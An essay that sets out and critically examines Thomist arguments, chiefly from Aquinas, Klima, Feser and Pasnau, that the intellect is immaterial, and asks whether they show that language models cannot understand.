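# Thomist arguments that the intellect is immaterial, applied to machine understanding

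## What the arguments claim and the ideas they use

Thomism is the school of philosophy that follows Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), the Dominican friar who worked Aristotle's account of nature and the soul into Christian theology. Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that the human intellect is immaterial. He uses "intellect" for the power by which people grasp what things are in general, and "immaterial" to mean that this power has no bodily organ, whereas sight has the eye. Thomists have mostly used this claim to argue against materialism and to support the soul's survival after death. In recent years some have also used it to argue that a language model, however fluent, understands nothing.

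### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. To understand something is to grasp it through concepts.
2. No material process can grasp a concept.
3. A language model is a material process.
4. So a language model does not understand, and its words mean something only through people.

Gyula Klima, a philosopher at Fordham University, gives nearly the whole chain of argument in the talk *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022). Klima takes from Aquinas the claim that universal concepts, such as *dog* or *triangle*, which apply to every instance of a kind, cannot exist in a material medium. Every computer anyone will ever build processes information in a material medium. Klima thinks the word "dog" in a computer's memory covers all dogs because people have tied it to a concept of theirs, as they have with the word "dog" on paper. From this Klima also concludes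 that a machine will never form a new concept and can only rework the ones people give it.

Step 1 relies on a definition of intelligence. Edward Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), a reply to four academics who had argued the opposite in *Nature*, defines intelligence as the linked abilities to form abstract concepts, join them into statements and infer one statement from others. Feser, an American philosopher and prominent defender of Thomism, holds that skill in mathematics or languages results from these abilities but does not itself constitute intelligence. He compares language models to stage magicians, whose tricks can improve forever without becoming magic. His conclusion is about what happens inside the machine, so better answers do not count against it. He expects more data and better algorithms to produce a more convincing simulation.

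If the first three steps are true, the first half of step 4 follows. The second half, about the machine's words, also needs a premise about where signs get their meaning when the thing that produces them has no understanding.

The arguments depend mainly on step 2. Aquinas gives three reasons for it in an early commentary, which Klima quotes in *Aquinas on the Materiality of the Human Soul*: the intellect can know bodies of every kind, understand universals, and understand itself. In 1992 the philosopher James Ross added a reason from modern analytic philosophy, that a thought can have one exact content and no physical process can. Feser (2013) defends Ross's version at length in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*.

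### What a language model does

Step 3 takes less explaining. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a type of network called a transformer, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model gives "Berlin" a high probability. To write an answer, the computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The adjustable numbers are set by training. In pre-training, as described in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), the model repeatedly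 predicts next or missing words in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word more probable. Fine-tuning continues this on smaller datasets, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the numbers to favor answers that score well. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a change of goal from predicting text to qualities such as helpfulness and sound reasoning.

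Neither side of the debate disputes that all of this is arithmetic on computer chips. Using terms from the philosopher John Searle, Feser says the machine is sensitive only to "syntax", the physical properties of the symbols it handles, and not to "semantics", the meanings that people attach to them.

This description does not by itself settle whether a machine understands. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical properties, not to meanings, yet people understand things. A Thomist accepts the point about neurons and concludes that people do not understand by means of them. The argument therefore does not depend on silicon or next-word prediction. If step 2 is true, no machine of any design can understand, and neither can the brain. The fact that a machine runs on physical properties shows very little if step 2 is false.

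### Seeing a triangle and understanding triangularity

Aristotle and Aquinas hold that every bodily thing is a unity of matter and form, a view called hylomorphism. Feser's *Progressive dematerialization* (2014) uses the example of a triangle drawn on a whiteboard. The ink is the matter, and triangularity is the form that makes the ink a triangle rather than a circle or a square. The same form also appears in geometry textbooks and in the sand at the beach, so form is associated with what is general. Matter is associated with what is particular, since this bit of ink exists only here, has slightly crooked sides and will disappear when someone wipes the board.

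Klima introduces a form as whatever in a thing makes a simple statement about it true. For example, "This kettle is hot" is true if the kettle's heat exists, and it is up to physics to find out what heat is.

For Aquinas, to know a thing is to receive its form without its matter. When a student looks at the board, the eye receives the shape and colour of what is written there, but not the ink. Brower and Brower-Toland (2008), in *Aquinas on Mental Representation*, point out that this cannot be the ordinary way of receiving a form. A kettle that receives heat becomes hot, but a person can think of heat without becoming hot, and can become hot without thinking of heat. The form has to be present in a special way that makes it stand for its object, and on their reading Aquinas does not analyse that way any further. They also warn that commentators disagree about even the basic elements of his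 account. If Brower and Brower-Toland are right, the idea of receiving forms does not explain what a machine lacks, and the Thomist has to explain it by some special feature of concepts, such as their universality.

The student sees one triangle, of one size, in one place. Sight works through a physical change that a particular object causes in an organ, so what sight presents is also particular. When the student looks away, the imagination can bring the figure back as an image, which Aquinas calls a "phantasm". This is still an image of a particular triangle. Feser observed in a post on the group blog What's Wrong with the World (2008) that anyone who pictures a triangle has to picture an equilateral, an isosceles or a scalene one, whereas the concept applies to all three.

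The intellect, by contrast, considers what makes the figure in the phantasm a triangle, that it is closed and has three straight sides, and ignores the size, the colour and the whiteboard. Aquinas calls this abstraction. In *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, a question of the *Summa*, he defines it as considering the nature of a kind of thing without the individual features that the phantasms represent. Abstraction produces a universal concept, which applies to every triangle, including those that nobody has drawn. Aquinas distinguishes an active intellect, which does the abstracting, from a passive intellect, which receives the result and keeps it. The active intellect produces a new likeness that represents only the general nature, and nothing moves from the phantasm into the intellect the way a body moves from one place to another.

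Aquinas argues that we can think of triangles apart from any material without thinking of them falsely, even though no triangle on any whiteboard exists that way. Similarly, someone can consider an apple's colour while paying no attention to the apple, and would be mistaken only if they asserted that the colour exists apart from the apple. Aquinas thought Plato made this mistake when he gave the forms an existence of their own.

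The triangle is an easy case because a person can think of one without thinking of any perceptible matter. The concept of a human being, however, has to include flesh and bones in general, though not those of any particular person.

It is hard to deny that a concept differs from a mental picture. Feser borrows an example from Descartes, the chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. The intellect easily distinguishes it from a figure with 1,002 sides, although the two look the same in the imagination. But this does not show that concepts are immaterial, because a brain or a computer could store something other than pictures. Feser extends the claim to the other kinds of mental representation that cognitive scientists propose, including "distributed representations", the patterns spread over many units that neural networks use. In *Progressive dematerialization* he compares building a concept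 from material representations to making a circle by adding sides to a polygon, which looks more and more like a circle but never becomes one. The comparison conveys the claim well but is not evidence for it, because it assumes the difference is one of kind, which is what step 2 is supposed to prove.

### The soul as the form of the body

For Aquinas, a soul is the first principle of life in a living thing, whatever that turns out to be. Worms and plants therefore have souls, and Klima remarks that theirs may be nothing more than the specific constitution of their bodies. The soul is to the living body roughly what triangularity is to the ink of a drawn triangle, except that ink survives losing its shape and an animal does not survive losing its soul. Aquinas also rejects the view, which he attributes to Plato, that a person is a soul using a body. People sense things, and sensing takes a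 body as well as a soul, so a person has to be both. This differs from the view of René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher whom the word "immaterial" tends to bring to mind, who took mind and body to be two substances, one that thinks and one that takes up space.

Klima raises the objection that this view looks like materialism in an old vocabulary. Aquinas replies that the human soul has one activity, understanding, that no organ carries out. He holds that whatever acts on its own must also exist on its own, so the human soul both organizes a body and can exist without one. The position depends entirely on the claim about understanding, which Klima states bluntly as "we do not think with our brains." On this account, the brain only prepares sensory information for the intellect to work on.

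An obvious objection is that a blow to the head can stop a person from thinking. Aquinas knew of such cases and used them in his argument. He argues that the intellect in this life cannot think of anything without turning to phantasms, the images supplied by the imagination, and that the imagination, unlike the intellect, has a bodily organ. Damage to that organ therefore keeps people from understanding even what they already knew. He also argues from experience that people trying to understand something make up examples for themselves, and that a good teacher supplies examples.

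Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's short book about memory (translated by John Burchill as *De Memoria et Reminiscentia*, 1962) illustrates the point with geometry. A geometer must draw a triangle of some definite size, but the proof does not use that size. Similarly, someone trying to understand what a human being is may picture a man three feet tall without understanding human beings as three feet tall. The mental picture, or phantasm, gives the intellect something to work on, as colour does for sight, but it is not the intellect's instrument.

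Aquinas's view is compatible with the effects of brain injury, but those effects do not support it over materialism. A materialist can explain them more simply by saying that brain damage stops thought because the brain was doing the thinking. To prefer Aquinas's explanation, one already needs a reason to believe that no organ could think.

Descartes's successors also had to explain how two substances with nothing in common could act on each other. Klima thinks Aquinas faces only the milder question of how information passes between two parts of a single system, and Klima leaves the mechanism open. Aquinas held that nothing bodily can make an impression on what has no body, which is why he needs an active intellect. The phantasm supplies the material, and the active intellect makes it intelligible. It is debatable whether this describes a mechanism or only identifies where one is needed.

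### Understanding and feeling

The Thomist arguments concern the intellect, while much of the present debate about machine minds concerns consciousness, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. Aquinas assigns sensation to bodily organs. On his account, seeing involves a change in the eye, and a very strong stimulus can damage a sense, whereas understanding something difficult makes simpler things easier to understand afterwards.

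Feser applies this to the modern puzzle of qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the taste of coffee or the look of red. Many opponents of materialism treat qualia as their best evidence, but Aristotelians hold that they belong to the body of an animal. Feser argues that qualia came to seem immaterial only because early modern philosophers redefined matter as particles in motion, without colour, smell or warmth. This does not commit Thomists to the view that an experience of red is nothing but the firing of neurons, because they deny that everything bodily reduces to its smaller parts.

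Feser distinguishes intellect by the ability to form concepts, combine them in judgments and reason from one judgment to another. Being directed at something is not enough. A dog's desire for food is directed at the food, yet Feser holds that dogs have no concepts. In Aristotelian terms, even the phosphorus in a match head is directed toward flame.

Evidence of feeling in a language model would therefore not affect the Thomist argument, since on this view a dog feels pain but understands nothing in the strict sense. Step 2 also does not show that a machine cannot feel. A Thomist who wants to deny that machines can feel needs a separate premise, for instance that only living animals have sensation and that they differ in kind from inorganic things.

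Other philosophers who deny that machines understand do appeal to consciousness. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) argues that a computer cannot recognize that it is stuck in an endless loop, because that requires self-consciousness, which computers appear to lack. Menuge writes as a substance dualist, closer to Augustine than to Aquinas, but intends the paper's arguments to work equally well for those who think of the soul as the form of the body. A Thomist could use the loop argument, but would then have to defend a claim about machine consciousness that the argument from concepts does not require.

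## The argument from the range of things the intellect can know

Aquinas gives his three reasons for calling the intellect immaterial in a commentary on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, the standard theology textbook of the medieval universities. They support one premise of a short argument about the soul. Klima reconstructed this argument for a debate with Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, at a meeting of American Catholic philosophers in November 2001, and the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics (2001) published both sides. In slightly simplified form it runs:

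1. Whatever has an operation that does not depend on matter has an existence that does not depend on matter.
2. The intellect has an operation that does not depend on matter.
3. Therefore the intellect has an existence that does not depend on matter.

An operation is anything a thing does, such as seeing or warming. Premise 1 is Aquinas's principle that whatever acts on its own must also exist on its own. For example, a hot stove warms a room, but heat does not. Premise 2 is the disputed one, and the three reasons are meant to support it. First, Aquinas argues that because the intellect can know bodies of every kind, it must be free of every bodily form. Second, a bodily organ could receive only particulars, not universals. Third, no power that works through an organ can understand itself.

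Premise 2 means only that no bodily organ carries out the operation, since the intellect still needs phantasms to work on. Pasnau points out that the argument therefore does not show that the soul can go on thinking after death. Aquinas would also have to prove that the intellect starts to think without phantasms after death, and Pasnau does not see how he could. This matters for immortality but not for the question about machines.

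Aquinas relied most on the argument from the range of things the intellect can know. Foster, in *Aquinas on the Immateriality of the Intellect*, calls it Aquinas's preferred argument and finds the two main arguments for immateriality in five of Aquinas's works. Foster observes that no opponent forced Aquinas to sharpen them. The major Islamic philosophers agreed that the intellectual soul is immaterial, and Aquinas believed that Plato and Aristotle did too. This lack of opposition may be why his statements of the argument are so brief.

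### The eye and the tongue

The argument comes from Aristotle's *On the Soul*. Aristotle reasons that since the mind can think of everything, it must not be mixed with anything, because whatever was mixed into it would get in the way. Lang finds the passage somewhat hard to understand and grants that critics can call Aquinas's version insufficiently rigorous.

Aquinas compares the intellect with the senses. The pupil of the eye has to be colourless to receive every colour, and a feverish person's tongue, coated with a bitter fluid, cannot taste anything sweet. In the same way, an intellect that had the nature of a particular body could not know all the others. But people can know the natures of all bodies, so the intellect is not a body. Aquinas adds that the intellect cannot work through a bodily organ either, since the organ's nature would interfere just as much, as when a coloured glass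 makes the liquid in it seem to have the colour of the glass.

Klima raises two objections to the simple version of the principle, that a knower cannot have in itself what it knows. First, for Aquinas, to know something is to receive its form. If a power of knowing must lack every form it can receive, it can never receive one, and nobody can know anything. Second, having one form does not always prevent a thing from receiving another of the same sort. A cold kettle can become hot, and someone can paint a red wall green.

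### Having a form and carrying information about it

Klima begins his answer by distinguishing the ordinary way of receiving a form from the way a knower receives one. When a baker cuts dough into a star, the dough has its new shape in what Aquinas's followers call *esse reale*, or real existence. Someone who looks at a red apple has its colour only in *esse intentionale*, the kind of existence a form has when something represents it.

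Brower and Brower-Toland thought that Aquinas leaves this second kind of existence unanalysed. Klima thinks it need not be mysterious, because it is just encoded information. The tiny pits in the surface of a music CD are a physical feature of the disc, and they also encode sounds that someone may have made years earlier. Burning the disc is a single physical process that gives it both the pits and the music. Pasnau accepts this account entirely. He and Klima therefore agree that a person thinks of something by having some real feature that encodes it, and they disagree only about whether that feature could be material.

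On this account, the principle becomes that the intellect must not really have the forms it carries as information. This explains how a power of knowing can work at all, but it is still unclear why the principle should be true. Klima considers heat-sensitive photographic film, which discolours according to the temperature of the bodies in front of it. The film's own temperature does not stop it from recording temperatures, but a permanent discolouration would, because film that is already overexposed cannot record anything more. So the film must not permanently have any of the features it uses as its code.

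This is much weaker than the principle Aristotle's comparison suggests. A black camera can photograph another black camera because its sensor, not its casing, records the picture. The pupil and the tongue seem to support the stronger principle only because Aristotle and Aquinas think these organs register a quality by taking it on. An organ that represents a quality in some other way can have that quality and still detect it.

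### The two ranges

Klima then tries to derive the immateriality of the intellect from the weaker principle. He uses R' for the range of all material natures, such as what it is to be a cow, a stone or an electron. He uses R for the range of features that the intellect really has and by which it represents the members of R'. On the CD, the pits would belong to R and the sounds to R'. Within each range, having one member excludes having another, as nothing can be both a cow and a stone. The argument, somewhat condensed, is this:

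1. A knower that can represent every member of R' cannot have any member of R permanently, by its nature. Otherwise it would always represent the same thing, like the overexposed film.
2. The intellect can represent every member of R'.
3. So the intellect has no member of R by its nature.
4. If R and R' are the same range, then the intellect has no material nature, and so it is immaterial.
5. If R and R' are different ranges, then the intellect can have some feature that is outside R'. Since R' contains all the material natures, that feature is immaterial, and so is the intellect that has it.

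Pasnau accepts the first three steps. He thinks R and R' cannot be the same range, because the members of R really exist in the intellect, and nobody who thinks of a stone has a stone in the intellect. The argument therefore depends entirely on step 5, which Pasnau thinks fails. A feature can be outside the range of material natures and still be material. It might be what Aristotelians call an accident, such as a colour or a shape, rather than the nature that makes a thing the kind of thing it is.

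For example, a mind might work like black-and-white film, representing each nature by its own pattern of greys. The pattern for a cow would be entirely material, though it would not be a cow or any other nature. So many patterns are possible that every nature could have its own. Pasnau very much doubts that any mind works this way, but the argument was supposed to show that no material mind could work at all, and it does not rule this one out.

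The lists of numbers that a language model uses for tokens are a code of roughly this sort. The electrical states that store them change from one text to the next, so none is a permanent feature of the chip in the way that overexposure is a permanent feature of the film. Whether the numbers really represent cows and stones to the model is a further question, but the argument from range gives no reason to think they could not.

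### The content fallacy

Pasnau suspects that Aquinas made a more general mistake, that of inferring what a thought is made of from what it is about. He named this the "content fallacy" in a 1998 paper. Saying that we think in pictures, for example, could mean that our thoughts are about pictures or that they are themselves pictures, and the second does not follow from the first. O'Callaghan (2015), in *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, illustrates the fallacy with a painting that does not smoke, although the pipe it depicts does.

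In the argument from range, Aquinas reasons that because the intellect can think about every material nature, it has no material nature itself. This is a slightly unusual case of the fallacy. Typically someone ascribes a feature of the object to the thought, but Aquinas concludes that the thought lacks a feature its objects have, namely being material. The gap in the reasoning is the same, because we cannot tell what someone's thoughts are made of from what they can think about unless we also know something about the code. Klima's version includes premises about the code, so it is not simply fallacious, and we have to examine step 5 to see whether it works.

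Catherine Deavel (2010) defends the principle that having a nature interferes with knowing it. In *Thomas Aquinas and Knowledge of Material Objects*, she argues that Pasnau and another critic, Norman Kretzmann, misunderstand the "proper objects" of cognition. A proper object is what a given power is suited to know, as colour is for sight. This helps explain why the pupil needs to lack only colour, while the intellect, which is suited to know every material nature, would have to lack them all. But it does not by itself solve the problem about codes, since heat-sensitive film is suited to record temperature even though it has a temperature itself.

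### Whether a finite brain has enough states

In reply to Pasnau, Klima first widens R'. People can understand what colours and shapes are, as well as what cows are, so R' has to include the natures of material accidents. R' then includes the patterns of grey after all.

This reply creates a difficulty for Klima's own argument, because he assumed there that the members of R' exclude one another. Being a cow and being a stone plausibly do, but a stone can be both grey and round. The reply is also not yet enough to defend step 5. If R is only a part of R', the two ranges differ, but R still contains nothing immaterial, because all its members are in R'. Klima therefore needs to show that R cannot be just a part of R', and he offers two arguments for this.

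One argument is that a brain has too few states to represent everything the intellect can know. Suppose a brain had only three states to represent things with. These states are material, so the intellect must be able to think about them, and representing each one takes up a state. That uses all three and leaves none to represent a cow. The same holds for any finite number of states. Klima relies on Aquinas's doctrine of "formal unity", by which every different kind of thing represented needs at least one representing form of its own. Klima also thinks it plausible that there are infinitely many material forms, which no finite number of brain states could cover.

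Klima admits that the problem disappears if the brain can have infinitely many distinct states, because an infinite set can be matched one to one with a part of itself, as the whole numbers can with the even numbers. But he doubts that a finite brain could have so many, and he thinks Pasnau has to show that it could.

The counting is correct, but it is a problem for a material mind only if human beings can think of every material nature, each through its own concept. No one has ever done so. A grid of 32 squares, each black or white, has about 4.3 billion patterns, enough for a new concept every second for a hundred years (about 3.2 billion seconds). An immaterial intellect would also have only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime. So what people have actually thought cannot show that they have more than a finite number of states, and Klima has to rely on what they could think.

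Aquinas says in *De veritate* that a universal concept applies to infinitely many individuals, but that our intellect knows infinitely many things only potentially. One concept of a dog applies to every possible dog, so knowing infinitely many dogs in this way would not require more than a finite brain. Klima's argument needs infinitely many *kinds*, all of which one mind could know.

A materialist can accept that a person could learn about any kind of thing without accepting that one brain has a separate state available for every kind, just as a small shelf can hold any book in a library but not all of them. This requires that the brain's code not be fixed in advance, so that a pattern of activity can stand for different kinds of things in different people, depending on what each has learned. That seems likely enough. Pasnau did not want to deny that the intellect can know all material natures,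 and called that denial the skeptic's last refuge. But the denial is reasonable if "all" means an infinite number of natures, each with its own concept under a single fixed code.

Even if Klima is right about finite brains, it follows only that a finite machine cannot represent every material nature, and it might still represent some. Aquinas likewise concludes that a bodily intellect could not know *all* bodies, although the example of the feverish tongue suggests that the interference would distort everything it knew. A Thomist therefore needs a different argument to conclude that a language model understands nothing.

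### The paradox about concepts that do not represent themselves

Klima's other argument is meant to work even if the brain has infinitely many states. He bases it on the paradox about sets that Bertrand Russell discovered in 1901. If all concepts are material, and the intellect can represent everything material, then we can ask of any concept whether it represents itself. The concept of a concept presumably does, since it is a concept, but the concept of a cow does not, since it is not a cow.

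We can form a concept, N, of all and only those concepts that do not represent themselves. If N represents itself, then it is not one of the concepts that N represents, so it does not represent itself. If N does not represent itself, then it is one of those concepts, so it does represent itself. Klima sees two ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to deny that N exists, which he considers absurd because we have just formed it. The other is to conclude that N is outside the range of the concepts that it represents. Since that range contains everything material, N must be immaterial.

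However, the paradox does not depend on what concepts are made of. In any group of things, some of which represent others, no member can represent exactly those members that do not represent themselves, because it would then represent itself if and only if it did not. This is true of both brain states and immaterial concepts.

We can also form the concept of all concepts, material or immaterial, that do not represent themselves, just as we formed N, by understanding a description. If that is enough to show that the concept exists, we get a contradiction again. Saying that the concept is immaterial does not help, because this description covers immaterial concepts too. A Thomist cannot easily reply that it makes no sense to ask whether an immaterial concept represents itself, since Aquinas holds that the intellect can understand itself and its own acts.

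Klima therefore needs another way to deal with the general paradox. He could say that we understand the description but that no concept represents exactly the things it describes, much as we understand "the barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves" although there can be no such barber. Or he could arrange concepts in levels, so that a concept of this kind can represent only concepts on levels below its own. A materialist could use either solution equally well. On the second, N would be outside the group of concepts it represents because it is on a higher level, and it could still be a state of the brain.

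Klima admits that this was not Aquinas's argument. He also points out that Pasnau admires an argument that no body can know itself, and that Pasnau therefore should not suppose that material states could represent everything material, including themselves. That is a fair point against Pasnau, but it makes the argument from range depend on the argument from self-knowledge.

### O'Callaghan's defence of Aquinas

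Critics also find the content fallacy in another of Aquinas's arguments, three articles after the argument from range in the *Summa*. Aquinas says that a person who understands a rock understands it simply as a rock, not as this particular one. He concludes that the intellect must receive the form of a rock without the conditions that make a rock this particular one. If the intellect contained matter, it would receive the form as something particular, as the senses do, and would know only particular rocks.

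Pasnau and Joseph Novak read Aquinas as arguing that thoughts are immaterial because they are about immaterial universals, which they consider a fallacy. John Haldane, who is more sympathetic, agrees that this is a fallacy but tries to repair the argument by denying any difference between a thought and its content. O'Callaghan replies that on Haldane's view the concept of a dog could bark.

O'Callaghan himself answers that Aquinas never held that we think about immaterial universals. We think about the natures of material things, which exist in the things themselves and are universal only as they exist in a mind. Aquinas makes this distinction in *Sentencia libri De anima*, his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, where he notes that Socrates is a man but not a species, even though man is a species. If the objects of thought are material, Aquinas cannot have inferred that thought is immaterial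 from the immateriality of its objects. O'Callaghan finds the accusation ironic because Aquinas accuses Plato of the reverse mistake of ascribing to things what is true only of how we think about them.

O'Callaghan seems largely right about what Aquinas meant, and Pasnau's account is close to O'Callaghan's. In *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas*, Pasnau describes the proper objects of the intellect as the natures of material objects, conceived universally, although he then calls them "abstracted, universal objects".

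But on O'Callaghan's reading, the argument proves much less than Haldane wanted. It shows only that the soul is a form and has no matter among its parts. The same is true of the souls of dogs and oak trees, and even of the shape of a bronze ball, which is not itself a piece of bronze. A physicalist, who believes everything is physical, has no reason to object. O'Callaghan says plainly that this argument does not count against physicalism, and that if Aquinas has an argument that does, it is the argument from range, which O'Callaghan does not defend.

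## The arguments from universal concepts and self-knowledge

Aquinas's other two reasons for calling the intellect immaterial are that it understands universals and that it understands itself. Pasnau, who rejects the argument from range, finds these two more promising. In the debate published by the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics, he says he has never seen an entirely persuasive argument from universal concepts, but has often felt that one is "lurking just beyond my grasp." Klima thinks the argument from universal concepts is the most likely of the three to succeed.

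### Why a universal concept might need an immaterial intellect

The written word "egg" applies to every egg and is only ink, but Klima holds that written words borrow their universality from concepts. He therefore looks for a reason why a concept, which arises naturally from what the senses supply, could not be physical. In simplified form, his argument is this:

1. Two things of the same kind are distinct because each has its own portion of matter, with particular dimensions, in a particular place at a particular time.
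2. To represent things as individuals is to represent these dimensions, places and times.
3. When a power of knowing gets this information from the action of the things themselves, it can represent it only by spatial and temporal features of its own.
4. So a power of knowing represents things as individuals if and only if it is material.
5. In universal concepts, the intellect does not represent things as individuals.
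6. So the intellect is immaterial.

Suppose two identical eggs lie side by side. Light from each egg falls on a different part of the retina, so the arrangement of active cells in the eye records the arrangement of the eggs. To form the concept *egg*, the intellect has to leave out which egg was on the left. Klima thinks that no physical medium can leave this out, because its own spatial features would still record it. On this view, only something without dimensions could hold a concept free of such information.

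Klima (2015), in *Universality and Immateriality*, finds support in Thomas Sutton, an Oxford Dominican who defended Aquinas around 1300. Sutton argues that two eggs that differed in form would differ in kind, so two eggs of the same kind can differ only through quantity, because only quantity has parts that are distinct yet alike in character. Klima adds that physical causes act only at particular places and times. Any bucket of water could put out a fire in his New York kitchen, but a bucket in Shanghai would arrive too late. He infers that the first record of an object in the senses includes its place and time, and that every later physical record keeps them.

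Pasnau notes that step 4 does not follow from the steps before it. They show at most that whatever represents individuals in this way is material. The argument needs the converse, that whatever is material represents things only as individuals. Klima answers by adding a premise he finds obvious: a power of knowing represents things by means of its spatial and temporal features if and only if it has such features.

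This is less obvious than Klima thinks. An engineer can copy the numbers of a language model from a computer in Texas to one in Norway and get the same answers, so the location of the numbers doesn't affect what they encode. Klima would exclude this case, because he means only the features that a thing has as a power of knowing. But a feature can represent something without recording anything about place. The needle of a kitchen scale represents a weight by its position, and it points to the same mark wherever on the pan the flour sits. The flour presses on a particular part of the pan, but the mechanism doesn't pass that information to the needle.

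Klima's argument depends on the claim that no physical process can discard information about place, but a scale does this when it weighs a bag of flour. The needle still registers one bag at one time, and nobody would call its position a concept.

### Natural necessity and possible machines

Klima concedes that two steps in the argument may not be logically necessary. One can suppose without contradiction that the senses encode an object's position by something other than a position, or that a physical medium holds a purely universal concept. He suggests that both are still impossible in nature, and he finds this "natural necessity" plausible because of the way physical causes act.

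A natural necessity would be enough for a conclusion about machines if it held for all matter. Engineers cannot build a perpetual motion machine, for example, even though the idea of one involves no contradiction. However, the concession changes the kind of evidence the argument needs. We can know that triangles have three sides without examining any, but a claim about what matter can do needs support from observation, and a single counterexample refutes it. Klima's main example is the retina, which is good evidence about eyes but weak evidence about every other way of processing information. The kitchen scale is already a counterexample to the general claim.

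The concession also limits which machines the argument covers. Klima's claim is about systems that receive information through senses and then process it. A language model that has learned only from text has never had a sensory record of an egg, so it has no record of an egg's position to remove. A Thomist may well conclude that such a model has no concept of an egg, but that would require a different argument, about how the model's words connect with eggs.

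Klima nevertheless draws a general conclusion about machines. *Aquinas vs. Buridan on the Universality of Human Concepts* (Klima 2022) refers to "a metaphysical limitation of artificial intelligence", and the podcast lecture *What Can We Learn from Aquinas About AI?* (Klima 2025) argues that human intelligence is metaphysically distinct even from artificial general intelligence. If a metaphysical limit is one that no machine could overcome under any laws of nature, an argument from natural necessity cannot establish it.

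### Two identical books

Pasnau also objects that Klima has the order of proof backwards. Aquinas holds that the intellect needs the senses to grasp material individuals and cannot do so by itself. But in every passage Pasnau has found, Aquinas derives this from the immateriality of the intellect. Step 5 therefore seems to assume what Klima wants to prove.

Klima replies that he needs only a weaker claim, that the intellect *sometimes* represents things without representing which individuals they are, as in the thought that eggs break easily. If such an act cannot be physical, the power that performs it must be immaterial. This answers the charge of circularity, since people can agree that they have general thoughts before deciding what thoughts consist of.

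Klima also benefits from not starting with Aquinas's stronger doctrine, because many later philosophers rejected it. *Singular Intellection in Medieval Commentaries on Aristotle's De anima* describes commentators who thought that the intellect knows individuals in some way. They reasoned that people know the difference between individuals and universals, and so must somehow know both. The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (died 1308) went further and denied step 1. According to the course notes *The general conflict between Aquinas and the Latin Averroists*, Scotus thought that a formal feature of a thing, its "thisness", makes it this individual, and that its matter does not. An immaterial intellect could then have at least a vague knowledge of individuals. If Scotus is right, Klima loses his reason for connecting individuality with matter.

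Pasnau also objects that the senses do not seem to represent what makes an individual distinct. If someone looked at a book on a table, and then at an exactly similar book on an exactly similar table, the two experiences would have the same content. So the person does not see whatever makes the books distinct. Pasnau thinks this is even clearer with smell.

Klima answers that a viewer who has both books in view sees that they are in different places. A person who sees them one after the other may confuse them, but that is a failure of recognition, which involves memory as well as sight. John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher at the University of Paris, had already made this distinction. If a trickster keeps swapping two identical eggs, an onlooker soon loses track of which egg started on the left, but never mistakes the egg now on the left for the egg now on the right.

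Klima is right about two books in view together, but in Pasnau's example the person sees one book at a time. Each book is straight ahead at the same distance and produces the same pattern on the retina. The experience is therefore a perception of one book and not of its twin because of its cause, which is light from that book, and not because of the pattern.

### How one sign can represent many things

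William of Ockham, an English Franciscan a generation younger than Scotus, gave the same answer. Scotus had observed that the eye does not distinguish one ray of sunlight from the next as the sun moves. He concluded that the senses respond to a nature that all the rays share, which is real but not a single thing in the way a ray is. As a nominalist, Ockham held that only individuals exist, so he rejected these shared natures. He agreed that a visual experience resembles two exactly similar things equally, and held that it is an experience of one rather than the other only because that one caused it.

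On Ockham's mature view, a universal concept is a particular mental act that represents many things. Klima (2011), in *Indifference vs. Universality of Mental Representation in Ockham, Buridan and Aquinas*, illustrates this with a video camera pointed at one of two identical eggs. The live picture is of that egg because a causal chain runs from the egg to the screen. If someone freezes the picture and takes the egg away, the picture fits both eggs equally well. By Ockham's standard it is now universal, though it is only a pattern on a screen.

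Buridan argued against Aquinas that universality does not prove immateriality. His example was a thirsty horse, which wants water but no particular water, even though its appetite is a bodily power. Buridan did believe that the human intellect is immaterial, but on faith. Jack Zupko, writing in the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics volume, explains that Buridan thought the evidence too weak for philosophy to settle how human souls are related to bodies.

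Historians disagree about how much Buridan meant to show with the horse example. Olaf Pluta takes him to credit animals with general concepts. Oelze (2018), in *Animal Rationality*, doubts this, because Buridan makes the same point about fire, which burns any wood it reaches but has no knowledge. A horse might likewise want any water without having a general representation of water, and a dog that fears stones might notice only that this stone resembles one that hurt it. On this reading, Buridan agreed that the senses represent individuals and denied only that they do so because they are material. If so, the horse is poor evidence that a physical thing can have a universal concept. But step 4 still fails if Buridan was right that being material does not make a representation singular.

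Buridan's own account of concepts starts from resemblance. If several things are alike in being white, whatever resembles one of them in that respect resembles them all. So once the intellect has separated a likeness of Socrates from the circumstances in which the senses perceived him, that likeness represents Plato and every other human being just as well.

Klima replies that representing many things indifferently is not the same as representing them universally. A recording of a song is a recording of one performance, even if the band could give another that sounded the same. The score represents the song itself, because it leaves out whatever belongs to a particular performance. The frozen picture of the egg also fits an egg-shaped piece of marble, so it is too indifferent to be the concept of an egg. Nor could anyone learn from one picture of one egg what all eggs have in common. Klima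 thinks Buridan does better than Ockham here, because things have to resemble one another in some definite respect. But he thinks this brings Buridan close to Aquinas, for whom a concept represents things in respect of their shared nature.

This reply is a convincing criticism of Ockham's theory of concepts, because a picture that could be of several things is not yet a concept of what they are. But it does not repair the argument for immateriality, and it exposes an ambiguity in the word "singular". Steps 1 to 3 connect matter with representations that record *which* individual they represent. The frozen picture is physical but does not record this. If Klima still counts it as singular because of the egg it came from, then a singular representation need not contain anything that distinguishes its object from others, and steps 1 to 3 no longer explain why a physical representation has to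 be singular.

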